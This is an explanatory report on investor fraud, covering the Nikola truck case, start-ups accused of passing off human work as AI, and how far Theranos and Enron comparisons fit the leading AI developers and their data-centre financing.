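The Nikola One was supposed to be an electric long-haul truck with a natural gas turbine to recharge its batteries. In August 2016 Milton replaced the turbine in the plans with a hydrogen fuel cell, which turns hydrogen into electricity and emits only water. He had already scheduled the unveiling for December. A few weeks before the event, his chief engineer told him the truck would not work by then, but Milton went ahead with it.

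On stage, he said he would chain off the seats so that nobody could drive the truck away. He also said it was "not a pusher", the trade's word for a show vehicle that people have to push. According to prosecutors and SEC (2021), the truck was in this condition:

- It had no fuel cell and no hydrogen tanks.
- Motors and gears were missing, and the control system was unfinished.
- The dashboard screens were tablets and similar displays showing pictures of speedometers and maps.
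- Electricity came partly through a cord from the wall, which someone had to unplug as the stage turned.
- Staff worked the headlights by remote control.

Unlike Apple's first iPhones, the Nikola One could not do its main job even briefly, and Nikola stopped developing it after the show.

About a year later, another company borrowed the truck for a commercial that would show the truck slowly approaching a stop sign. Three times, the crew towed it to the top of a slope, and the driver released the brakes and let it roll down. According to the indictment, Nikola had removed the batteries and turbine in case of fire, and the crew taped up a door to stop it falling off.

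Milton attended the shoot and had an employee cut the raw footage into a short clip, which the SEC says ran at two to three times the real speed. Nikola posted the clip in January 2018 with the words "Behold, the Nikola One in motion."

The caption was a half-truth. The truck was in motion, but people watching a truck maker's film of its truck on a road will assume that the engine is running. The clip stayed online until at least September 2020, when the public could already buy Nikola's shares.

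### Hydrogen at a price that nobody had paid

Nikola planned to lease its trucks with the fuel included and make the hydrogen itself by splitting water with electricity. Milton said in December 2019 that the station at its Phoenix headquarters could produce over 1,000 kilograms a day. In 2020 he repeatedly claimed that Nikola had cut the cost of hydrogen from $16 a kilogram to less than $4, and sometimes he said less than $3.

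Nikola had never made any hydrogen. The Phoenix station could only store and dispense hydrogen bought from a supplier, and the city had refused a permit for production equipment in 2018. Milton's prices were targets from the company's financial models, and they depended on cheap electricity that Nikola had no contract to buy.

A rough calculation shows how much that missing contract mattered. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $2.20 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity is 80% of the total cost, the middle of Nikola's own range, the hydrogen costs $2.75. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with other costs unchanged, it costs $4.95, well above the $4 at which Milton said hydrogen would match diesel.

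Milton described orders the same way. Nikola had about 14,000 reservations for trucks, and customers could cancel about 13,200 of them at any time for any reason. The other 800 were binding only if Nikola met certain conditions. Nikola's filings disclosed that reservations were cancellable, but in a July 2020 podcast Milton called them contracts worth "billions and billions and billions and billions of dollars".

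The SEC quotes a message that shows how little a reservation could mean. A customer had asked for 50 trucks, with a deposit of $500 each. Milton put the customer down for 100 at $250 each and pointed out that all of them were refundable. The total deposit was still $25,000, but Nikola could count twice as many trucks. In 2018 Nikola refunded every deposit but kept the reservations on its books.

Milton also promoted a pickup truck, the Badger, which he said Nikola had built "from the ground up". According to prosecutors, contractors built the two prototypes from Ford pickups. Milton had them fitted with hydrogen fuelling ports, although both ran on batteries. He promised drivers a drinking fountain supplied by the fuel cell, then searched the internet to find out whether the water was drinkable.

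### A listing without a quiet period

Nikola went public by merging with VectoIQ, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own that raises money to merge with a private company. Nikola and VectoIQ announced the merger in March 2020 and completed it on 3 June, and VectoIQ's shares became Nikola's.

In an ordinary initial public offering (IPO), executives must largely keep to what is in the official offering documents until forty days after trading begins. SPAC mergers had no such quiet period. Companies that merged with SPACs also commonly assumed that their forecasts were covered by a legal safe harbour that doesn't apply to IPOs. These differences made SPAC mergers attractive to businesses with large plans and no sales. The SEC removed the safe harbour for SPAC mergers in 2024.

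Milton said on a podcast that he had wanted to "communicate with the market" himself. He posted about 137 tweets in 2019 and 2,283 in 2020, and gave dozens of podcast and television interviews. He told audiences to follow his accounts for "accurate data". He also tracked how many users of Robinhood, a share-trading app popular with beginners, were buying Nikola. When an executive said that callers knew nothing about the company except that friends had told them to buy, Milton answered, "That's how you build a foundation. Love it."

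Large investors could learn much more about Nikola than small ones could. Before the merger, investment firms put in $525 million at $10 a share, after a chance to inspect Nikola's books, tour its buildings and question its engineers. The shares opened at about $34 on 3 June and at $93 on 9 June, after Milton announced that Nikola would take reservations for the Badger and claimed that a prototype already existed. Small investors who bought at that price paid more than nine times as much per share as the firms.

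Milton had strong reasons to care about the share price. He took $70 million in cash when the merger closed and could sell the rest of his shares after six months. In August he earned another 4.9 million shares because the price had stayed above set levels. The board was poorly placed to restrain him. In January he had told a director that the most important thing was "that I fully control the board at all times". Cohen Milstein's *Second Amended Complaint* (2023), filed in a shareholder lawsuit, accused the boards of both Nikola and VectoIQ of going along with his statements.

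### The short seller finds the hill

Bloomberg News reported on 17 June 2020 that the Nikola One had lacked essential parts at its unveiling. Milton attacked the reporter on Twitter, threatened to sue, and texted a director that the share price had risen after his response.

On 8 September General Motors agreed to engineer and build the Badger in return for an 11% stake in Nikola. Two days later Hindenburg Research, an American short seller, called the company "an intricate fraud" in a long report, *Nikola*. Hindenburg disclosed that it had bet against the shares, but it also published evidence that readers could check.

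In text messages, a former employee said the company had towed the truck up a hill and let it roll down. Hindenburg identified the road, a straight two-mile stretch near Grantsville, Utah, with a 3% slope. An investigator put an SUV in neutral at the top, and it rolled 2.1 miles and reached 56 miles an hour. Hindenburg also published a photograph of the cable under the stage. It found that in a video about its own technology, Nikola had covered the maker's label on a part with masking tape.

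Nikola first denied everything without giving details, and its shares fell 15% on 11 September, according to Bloomberg's *Nikola Slumps After No-Details Denial of Short-Seller Report* (2020). It gave a longer reply on 14 September, which Fleet.ie reproduces in full in *Nikola Sets the Record Straight on False and Misleading Short Seller Report*. Nikola insisted that the truck was not a pusher because it was "designed to be powered and driven by its own propulsion", but also said it had decided not to finish making the truck drive. It argued that it had never claimed the truck in the film was moving under its own power, and that its private investors at the time knew what the truck could do.

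In that reply, Nikola conceded the central point but ignored the people who found the film in 2020, after its shares were publicly traded. In *We View Nikola's Response As a Tacit Admission of Securities Fraud*, Hindenburg noted that Nikola had not addressed Milton's claim that the truck "fully functions".

Nikola did correct some of Hindenburg's report. Hindenburg was confident that the "game-changing" battery Milton announced in 2019 had never existed, and found no sign of the university research he later said was behind it. The SEC's complaint shows that the research project did exist and that Nikola had agreed to pay $250,000 for it. But Hindenburg was right to doubt that Nikola had a battery ready for a truck. The project had produced only coin-sized cells in a laboratory, and the professor thought even a larger prototype was about a year away.

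Milton resigned on 20 September, and the shares fell from $34.19 to $19.46 over the next week. They had already lost more than half their June value before Hindenburg published its report, so it is hard to say how much of any investor's loss came from the fraud.

Nikola's lawyers later reviewed the claims and found nine statements, seven of them by Milton, that were "inaccurate in whole or in part, when made", according to Bloomberg's *Nikola Probe Finds Some of Founder’s Claims Were ‘Inaccurate’*. In a filing quoted in a news report that Cimple reposted, the company maintained that this did not amount to an "intricate fraud". General Motors abandoned the original deal that November.

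In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC held the company responsible for Milton's statements as well as its own. NYU's record of the case lists a fund for harmed investors. But the company paid the penalty, so investors who had kept their shares helped pay for their own compensation.

### The verdict and the sentence

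Milton went on trial in New York in September 2022 and did not testify. His lawyers argued that he was an enthusiast describing plans, that he had followed the company's approved message, and that investors could read the facts in its filings.

The filings were the strongest part of this defence, since anyone who checked them would have learned that the reservations were cancellable. But Milton had told small investors to rely on his social media accounts, where he contradicted the filings. The words "We can now produce it" also describe a present ability rather than a plan.

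In October the jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of a second securities fraud count. One of the wire fraud counts concerned a Utah ranch, whose seller had accepted Nikola stock options as part of the price. In December 2023 Judge Edgardo Ramos sentenced Milton to four years in prison and fined him $1 million. Prosecutors had wanted about eleven years. Ramos let him stay free during his appeal.

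### Bankruptcy and a pardon

Nikola eventually began selling trucks, a battery model in 2022 and a hydrogen one in 2023, but it recalled all the battery trucks after fires and lost money on both models. It had sold only a few hundred trucks when it filed for bankruptcy on 19 February 2025, and it still owed the SEC part of the $125 million.

President Trump fully pardoned Milton in late March 2025, before Milton had served any of his prison sentence. Trump said prosecutors had pursued Milton for supporting him, but the federal inquiries began in September 2020, during Trump's first term. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's campaign effort shortly before the 2024 election. The same week as the pardon, Trump commuted Carlos Watson's sentence hours before Watson was due to enter prison. A jury had convicted Watson of defrauding investors in the media start-up Ozy.

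Earlier that month, prosecutors had asked Ramos to order Milton to pay shareholders about $680 million in restitution. The pardon ended the matter before Ramos ruled.

A pardon covers federal crimes but not civil claims, so the SEC could continue or drop its lawsuit against Milton, and shareholders could still sue. Nikola had also won about $165 million from him in arbitration in 2023, largely to recover the cost of its settlement, and that claim became one of the bankrupt company's assets. But shareholders are paid after creditors in a bankruptcy, so they could expect little or nothing from the claim.

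A president can pardon someone for any reason without reviewing the trial, so Milton's pardon is not evidence that the jury was wrong. It also does not explain why the threat of prison failed to stop him, because he could not have counted on a pardon when he made his claims in 2020.

The pardon's effect on other founders depends on how they judge their own chances. Suppose a founder sees a one-in-four risk of conviction and a four-year sentence, or one year in prison on average. If one convicted founder in ten is pardoned at random, that average falls only to about eleven months. But pardons are not random, and a founder with money and political connections, both of which a successful fraud can supply, may expect a much better chance of getting one. Elizabeth Holmes had asked for clemency by January 2026, but one pardon and one request are too little evidence to tell whether anyone now lies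 more readily to investors.

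## Start-ups that sold human work as AI

Nate, a shopping app, allegedly relied on people in a call centre in the Philippines to type in orders. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this, and raised about $42 million. This is an alleged case of AI washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI when it does not, or that its AI is more capable than it is. The name comes from "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how much a product or company helps the environment.

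Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the case. Most of the public evidence comes from the SEC's civil complaint and a criminal indictment, which give only the government's side.

### One tap to buy anything

Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to spare people from filling in checkout pages. A shopper buying trainers would tap "buy", and the app would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. Nate charged $1 for this.

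Online checkout is hard to automate because every shop designs its checkout page differently and keeps changing it. An ordinary bot follows steps written for one site and breaks when the site changes, as Saniger pointed out in his slides for investors. Nate's neural networks, programs that learn from examples, were supposed to read any shop's page much as a person does.

In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a human had to intervene. He replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" and that it was above 99% on the most important sites. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. The investor put in $4 million five weeks later. A second funding round raised about $34 million and closed in June 2021, the same month an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares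 that month, whereas Elizabeth Holmes never sold any of hers.

Saniger qualified his answer about the success rate by asking the investor to look at "the automation piece only" and to assume that Nate's users represented the entire world. His lawyers could argue that he was describing how often the software succeeded when it ran, not how often it ran. If software attempts 100 orders out of 10,000 and completes 95, its success rate is 95%, but it has automated less than 1% of the orders. His lawyers would still have to address the investor's question, which was about human involvement, and the SEC's allegation that Nate had no functioning AI model for the app.

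The automation rate determined whether Nate could grow cheaply. In a hypothetical case where a worker costs $5 an hour and takes six minutes per order, each order handled by hand costs 50 cents in labor.

| For a million orders | 95% automated | None automated |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from shoppers | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Orders placed by hand | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hours of human work | 5,000 | 100,000 |
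| Cost of that work | $25,000 | $500,000 |

An investor who believed the first column would have thought they were buying a software company, but the second column describes a call centre, which has to hire more people as it wins more customers.

### How Nate allegedly hid the workers

Nate used hundreds of contractors, whom it called "purchasing assistants", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret. The SEC says he also forbade the engineers to discuss the state of the AI with colleagues, so most employees did not know how much was automated.

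Saniger also allegedly had the contractors remove Nate's name from their social media profiles, according to *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* by the White & Case lawyers Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault.

Investors who tried the app saw it work because engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. Saniger also gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could rush through any orders those people placed later. Theranos did something similar when it tested important guests' blood on other companies' machines. Saniger had told one fund that an order took ten seconds on average. An investor could have checked this by ordering from an email address that Nate did not recognise and timing the result.

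In October 2021 a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of orders, and Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. Around the same time, he told the engineers to build bots, which he had disparaged to investors. The bots soon handled a significant share of purchases.

Prosecutors do not dispute that Saniger meant to build the AI. Nate bought technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. Prosecutors wrote that automation "was always the goal, it was never the reality", in a passage quoted in The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025). If they are right, Nate is a clear example of "fake it till you make it", much like the imaginary insurance start-up with forty clerks in the back office.

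### The exposé and the court case

In June 2022 the technology news site The Information reported that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for a significant portion of Nate's purchases in 2021. Some orders went through hours after the shopper tapped "buy". The reporter's sources had direct knowledge of the company, and one said that Nate had not told at least some potential investors about the manual work.

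The article also reported that few people used Nate. Late in 2021 the company gave new customers $50 to spend, and some opened several accounts to collect it more than once. Orders jumped, then fell back to their old level when the offer ended. AI that worked would have cut Nate's costs but might not have saved the company.

After the article, Saniger allegedly told investors that Nate used people only to check payment risks, label data, help train the AI and complete purchases in rare, awkward "edge cases". This would have been normal practice if it had been true. After failing to close its next funding round, Nate shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

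Prosecutors and the SEC brought cases against Saniger in April 2025. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test*, a memo by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the latest detailed account of the schedule. Pretrial motions were due in September 2026, and the judge set a conference for 5 November. The SEC's case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. No ruling on the charges appears to have become public by early December 2026.

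### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a listed company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the system was fully automated and removed the need for human order-takers. In late 2023 Bloomberg, citing Presto's own filings, reported that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders.

In January 2025 Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC found that Presto had not disclosed the human help or that another company owned some of the technology. It treated this as negligence rather than deliberate deceit and imposed no fine.

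Three months later Saniger faced prison for what Cohen and colleagues call similar conduct. They take the harsher treatment as a sign that prosecutors had grown more confident about AI cases. Their firm represented Presto, though, and the cases differ in an important way, since prosecutors say Saniger knew the automation rate and tried to hide it with a restricted dashboard and a list of people to fool. If a jury believes that, it will be hard to call his statements careless.

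### When human help is honest

Nearly every AI product depends on people to label the examples it learns from, check its output and take over when it fails. A start-up may also do a job entirely by hand at first, to find out whether anyone wants the service before paying for software. None of this is fraud if investors know about it. Saniger could have told investors that contractors placed the orders and that the investment would pay for automation. That would have been true, though he might have raised less money.

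Outsiders sometimes mistake ordinary human help for fakery. Amazon's Just Walk Out system used cameras and sensors to let shoppers leave a store without stopping at a till. In 2023 The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India were labelling images and videos to train the system and double-checking some purchases. Hardly anyone reacted until almost a year later, when a distorted version of the story went viral, in which people in India watched shoppers and rang up their goods. Still, the number of purchases they checked matters. The Information put it at about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, a figure Amazon called inaccurate.

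Whether human help makes a claim false depends on how much of it there is and on the wording. Suppose people complete 30% of an app's orders. The company can truthfully say "Our app uses AI" or "AI completes most orders", but not "Fully automated". "People help in edge cases" is misleading at best, because three orders in ten are not rare exceptions. Nisli notes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2026) that Nate's alleged claims were specific and included numbers, and that the line is much less clear when a company exaggerates how much it automates.

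*The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) suggests that companies state which decisions software makes alone, which it helps a person make, and which people mostly make themselves, and whether they own or license the technology. Christie and Manningham represent investors who sue, so they have an interest in strict standards, but a company that followed this advice could not have made Presto's two omissions.

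Customers are affected as well as investors. Nate's shoppers thought software was entering their details, when a stranger may have been typing them in. The charges against Saniger concern only what he told investors.

### From small fines to a 20-year sentence

The SEC settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia claimed that its AI could spot companies and trends "about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

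That June the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up. It was the first time the agency had taken an AI-washing claim to court without a settlement already agreed. In September it charged the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company. Kubient's offering documents had claimed that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products, and the SEC alleged that no data supported this. The executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which prosecutors described as an accounting fraud, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

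Ramil Palafox received the longest sentence, 20 years, from a federal court in February 2026. He sold memberships in PGI Global, a company that advertised a nonexistent AI trading platform for digital currencies. He took in about $198 million, spent more than $57 million of it on himself and paid earlier investors with money from later ones.

Similar schemes continue. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the SEC's latest target, a supposed AI trading platform whose operators allegedly impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. These cases count as AI washing, but we can learn little from them about founders like Saniger, because such fraudsters could have run the same scheme with gold mines instead of AI.

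The SEC is also looking at what established companies tell investors. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). He named no companies. An advisory committee had recommended in December 2025 that listed companies define what they mean by "AI", but this is not a rule. The SEC has relied on the ordinary law against false statements to investors. But it does not routinely review private companies' pitch slides, so it usually learns about a company like Nate from a tip or a news story.

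Shareholders also filed seven AI-related class actions in the United States in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. Filing a suit does not prove its claims, and the number may have risen partly because many more companies now talk about AI.

Two of these suits show how courts treat claims about how well an AI works when nobody disputes that it exists. Upstart, a lending platform, said its model had a "significant advantage" over FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings, and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy. The court let the claim proceed even though the first phrase sounds like puffery, partly because the shareholders alleged that the model lacked these advantages, and anyone could verify whether it had them. In the other suit, shareholders of Opendoor, which buys and resells homes, alleged that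 its pricing algorithm could not adjust to a changing market and that people did the work instead. The court found that they had adequately alleged false statements. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

### Real AI, invented customers

Many frauds at AI companies have little to do with AI. In November 2024 prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, founder of AllHere, which made AI tools for schools, with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft. They accused her of "inflating the company's financials" to get millions of dollars from investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). Prosecutors brought similar cases that year against the founders of SKAEL, over its revenue, and Centricity, over a falsified customer list.

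The largest such case came in April 2026, when prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training and education. The company reported $421 million of revenue for 2023, and prosecutors allege that at least 90% of it was fake. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged method, known as round-tripping. In a simple version, a company sends $10 million to a friend's shell company and calls it an expense or an investment. The shell company then sends the money back as payment for software. Neither company has gained any money, but the first can now report $10 million of sales.

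Prosecutors still promoted the case as one about AI, and joked that the "truly artificial part" was the customers and revenue. That framing is fair, since investors may have been less careful because the company sold AI. But testing the product, which can reveal that people are doing its work, would not reveal invented sales. To find those, someone has to call the customers and trace the payments.

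| Company | Alleged lies about the technology | Alleged lies about sales or customers | Outcome or stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Yes | Not central | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Presto | Yes | No | Settled without admitting or denying; no fine |
| Kubient | Yes | Yes | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
| Joonko | Yes, in the SEC's case | Yes | Founder charged in 2024 |
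| AllHere | No | Yes | Founder charged in 2024 |
| iLearningEngines | No | Yes | Two former executives charged in 2026 |

The SEC and prosecutors charged Joonko's founder on the same day. The SEC objected to her claims about "seven different AI algorithms" and to her sales figures. The indictment left out the algorithms and concentrated on a forged bank statement and fictitious purchase orders, according to Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. A forged bank statement is easier to prove than a false claim about AI, because there is less room to argue about what it means.

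Builder.ai, a London start-up, is the case people most often get wrong. It raised more than $400 million from investors including Microsoft by promising to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza, with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. When the company collapsed in May 2025, a false story spread online that Natasha was 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot.

Former engineers told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that this was false. They said Natasha was real software that used other companies' language models, and that human developers openly wrote much of the code for customers' apps. The story may have caught on because of a more serious report from 2019, when The Wall Street Journal found that the company, then called Engineer.ai, relied on human engineers for most of the work it credited to AI. The company may have exaggerated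 its AI in 2019 and still had a real chatbot six years later.

The evidence about its revenue is much firmer. Bloomberg reported that in 2025, under a new chief executive, Builder.ai cut its figure for 2024 sales from the $220 million it had given lenders to about $55 million. A lender then seized most of its cash, and the company could not pay its staff. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts for years, which would look like round-tripping. VerSe denied it. Investors could not have discovered the $165 million gap in sales by testing Natasha.

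## How far the comparison fits the leading AI developers

Some critics compare the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, with Enron or Theranos. They may mean that the companies exaggerate what their models can do or how safe the models are, or that the companies or their suppliers hide how much they owe. Outsiders can check much of what the models can do by using them, but the debts and the safety claims are much harder to check.

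### Marcus's comparison with WeWork and Theranos

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, compared OpenAI with both WeWork and Theranos in October 2024. Investors valued WeWork, which rented out office space, at $47 billion in early 2019, a few months before it had to abandon its first public sale of shares. Marcus thought OpenAI, then worth about $150 billion, had the same combination of a charismatic founder, a huge valuation and a doubtful business plan.

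Marcus had generally avoided the Theranos comparison because OpenAI kept releasing products that customers could try for themselves. But a graph from an OpenAI employee gave him "major Theranos vibes". Its curve of progress ran through real release dates and on into the future, with no label on the vertical axis. The latest step, from GPT-4 to a model called o1, was about three times as tall as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Marcus thought the earlier step was much larger. He still leaned towards comparing OpenAI to WeWork, "a real business that was for a while greatly overvalued".

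The graph deserved the criticism, but its curve had no units, which makes it close to puffery. Theranos made specific false claims about what its technology could already do, and it kept outsiders from testing the Edison, its blood-testing device.

Since then, outsiders have confirmed results that would have been very hard to fake. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). To fake this result with hidden workers, as Nate did with its orders, OpenAI would have needed a mathematician who could solve a problem that had been open for 80 years.

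The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. But the institute built and ran the test, so OpenAI could not have staged it.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions, underestimated progress the most, while the AI companies' leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish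 than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

So the Theranos comparison fails on capability. The WeWork comparison is harder to dismiss, because WeWork also had real customers and fast-growing revenue. It signed long leases on buildings and rented out the space for short periods, which left it exposed if demand fell. AI companies and their suppliers have made similar long commitments.

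### Meta's Llama 4 benchmark entry

At least one leading developer has overstated a model's results. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. That score put it in second place. The version Meta let the public download was a different one, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and changed its rules.

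Meta had noted in small print that the tested model was "optimized for conversationality", so its claim was a half-truth rather than an invention. But many readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could use. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

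*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score can get an inflated result by luck, even if every version is equally good. If random variation in the votes typically moves a score by about 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average.

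Outsiders discovered the switch within days because they could download the model and compare it with the one on LMArena.

### How data-centre commitments stay off the balance sheet

Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the computing that AI needs. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company that borrows to build one can keep some of the debt off its balance sheet by using a special-purpose entity (SPE), as Enron did.

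For example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl created a separate entity for Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, and that entity took on $27 billion of debt, according to International Business Times' *Analysts Hear Echoes Of Enron In AI Data Center Financing* (2026). Meta is the only tenant and makes the construction decisions. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said that Blue Owl's funds would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. Meta's leases last four years at first, with options to extend. Lenders would be reluctant to finance such a specialised building on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a guarantee that covers the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and the site has lost too much value, Meta must make up some of the difference, up to a limit.

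Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A tenant promises that the building will be worth at least $20 billion when it leaves.

| Demand for AI when the tenant leaves | Value of the building | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $25 billion | Nothing |
| Weak | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| Very weak | $5 billion | $15 billion |

Under its guarantee, Meta, the tenant, has to pay most when demand for AI collapses, which is also when its own AI business is likely to be doing badly. Enron's Raptors had a similar flaw. But Meta can pay from a very profitable advertising business, and it told shareholders about the guarantee, whereas Enron kept secret the promises that made some of its deals a sham.

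The Japanese newspaper Nikkei examined the five companies' financial statements and estimated that their "hidden debt" from such commitments had grown eightfold in four years to $1.65 trillion (Yamada, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, 2026). Their balance sheets showed $1.35 trillion of debt. *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, says that under current rules a company does not record a lease on a data centre that has not opened, or a long-term order for chips that have not arrived. Oracle's total had reached $273 billion by the end of May, more than 30 times its level four years earlier.

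"Debt" is a loose word for some of these commitments. A company that orders chips for next year has to pay for them, but it will also receive them. The danger is that it may no longer need the chips by then and be unable to cancel the order. The commitments aren't quite hidden, either. The Wire noted that the companies disclose them, though not where most investors look. They usually appear in the notes to the accounts. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria on the difference: "Enron's crime was hiding them."

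The companies reply that future income will cover the bills. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had about $1.45 trillion of orders in hand at the end of March, mostly for cloud services. Some of those orders come from AI developers that may need new investors' money to pay. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that the arrangements looked modest beside the nearly $700 billion of operating cash that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would generate in 2026. He compared that cash with forecast investment of just over $600 billion. By October the four companies planned to invest a combined total of as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune, and The Next Web reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in.

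Oracle has less room for error because it relies more on debt, which City AM put at 84% of its capital, compared with 10% at Alphabet. Investors filed two class actions against Oracle in early 2026, alleging misleading or missing disclosures about its AI spending and future borrowing, according to Brattle's *Risk Disclosure Lessons for AI Cos. From Dot Com Era* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

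Some of the profits also depend on estimates. Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion of gains in the first quarter of 2026, mainly on unsold stakes in private companies. ProMarket noted that such gains made up nearly half of Alphabet's record $62.6 billion profit, and that Anthropic reportedly accounted for most of the portfolio. Like Enron with its mark-to-market profits, Alphabet reported these gains before receiving any cash. But Enron often estimated prices itself, while the value of a stake in a start-up is normally based on the price investors paid in its latest funding round. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, so anyone can now check the price of that stake.

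### Nvidia and the customers it funds

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI and invests in companies that buy them. The Guardian's *Nvidia insists it isn't Enron* reports that the company struck at least $125 billion of deals in 2025 and likens them to vendor financing, where a supplier lends customers the money to buy its goods.

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $3 billion to make. The supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, and it owns shares in the start-up, but it has $3 billion less cash than before. If the start-up thrives, the shares may be worth far more than $3 billion. If it fails, the supplier writes off the $10 billion and has lost $3 billion overall, after already reporting the $7 billion profit to investors.

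These sales involve real chips that somebody can use, unlike the fake sales that prosecutors allege at iLearningEngines. It is unclear how many chips customers would buy with their own money.

Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025) reported that Nvidia sent analysts a memo in November 2025 answering criticism by Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, and by other writers. "Unlike Enron", Nvidia wrote, it "does not use Special Purpose Entities to hide debt and inflate revenue". It pointed to a single guarantee, worth at most $860 million, that its accounts disclosed. Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* quotes the passage and mocks the memo, but agrees that Nvidia is nothing like Enron.

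The Verge's *Nvidia’s ‘I’m Not Enron’ memo has people asking a lot of questions* also accepted Nvidia's statement as true but said it missed the point. Nvidia has invested in "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that buy its chips and rent out the computing power. The neoclouds are separate companies with their own debts, so Nvidia has no need to hide anything. Luria called the practice unhealthy but legal, and said any investor could see it.

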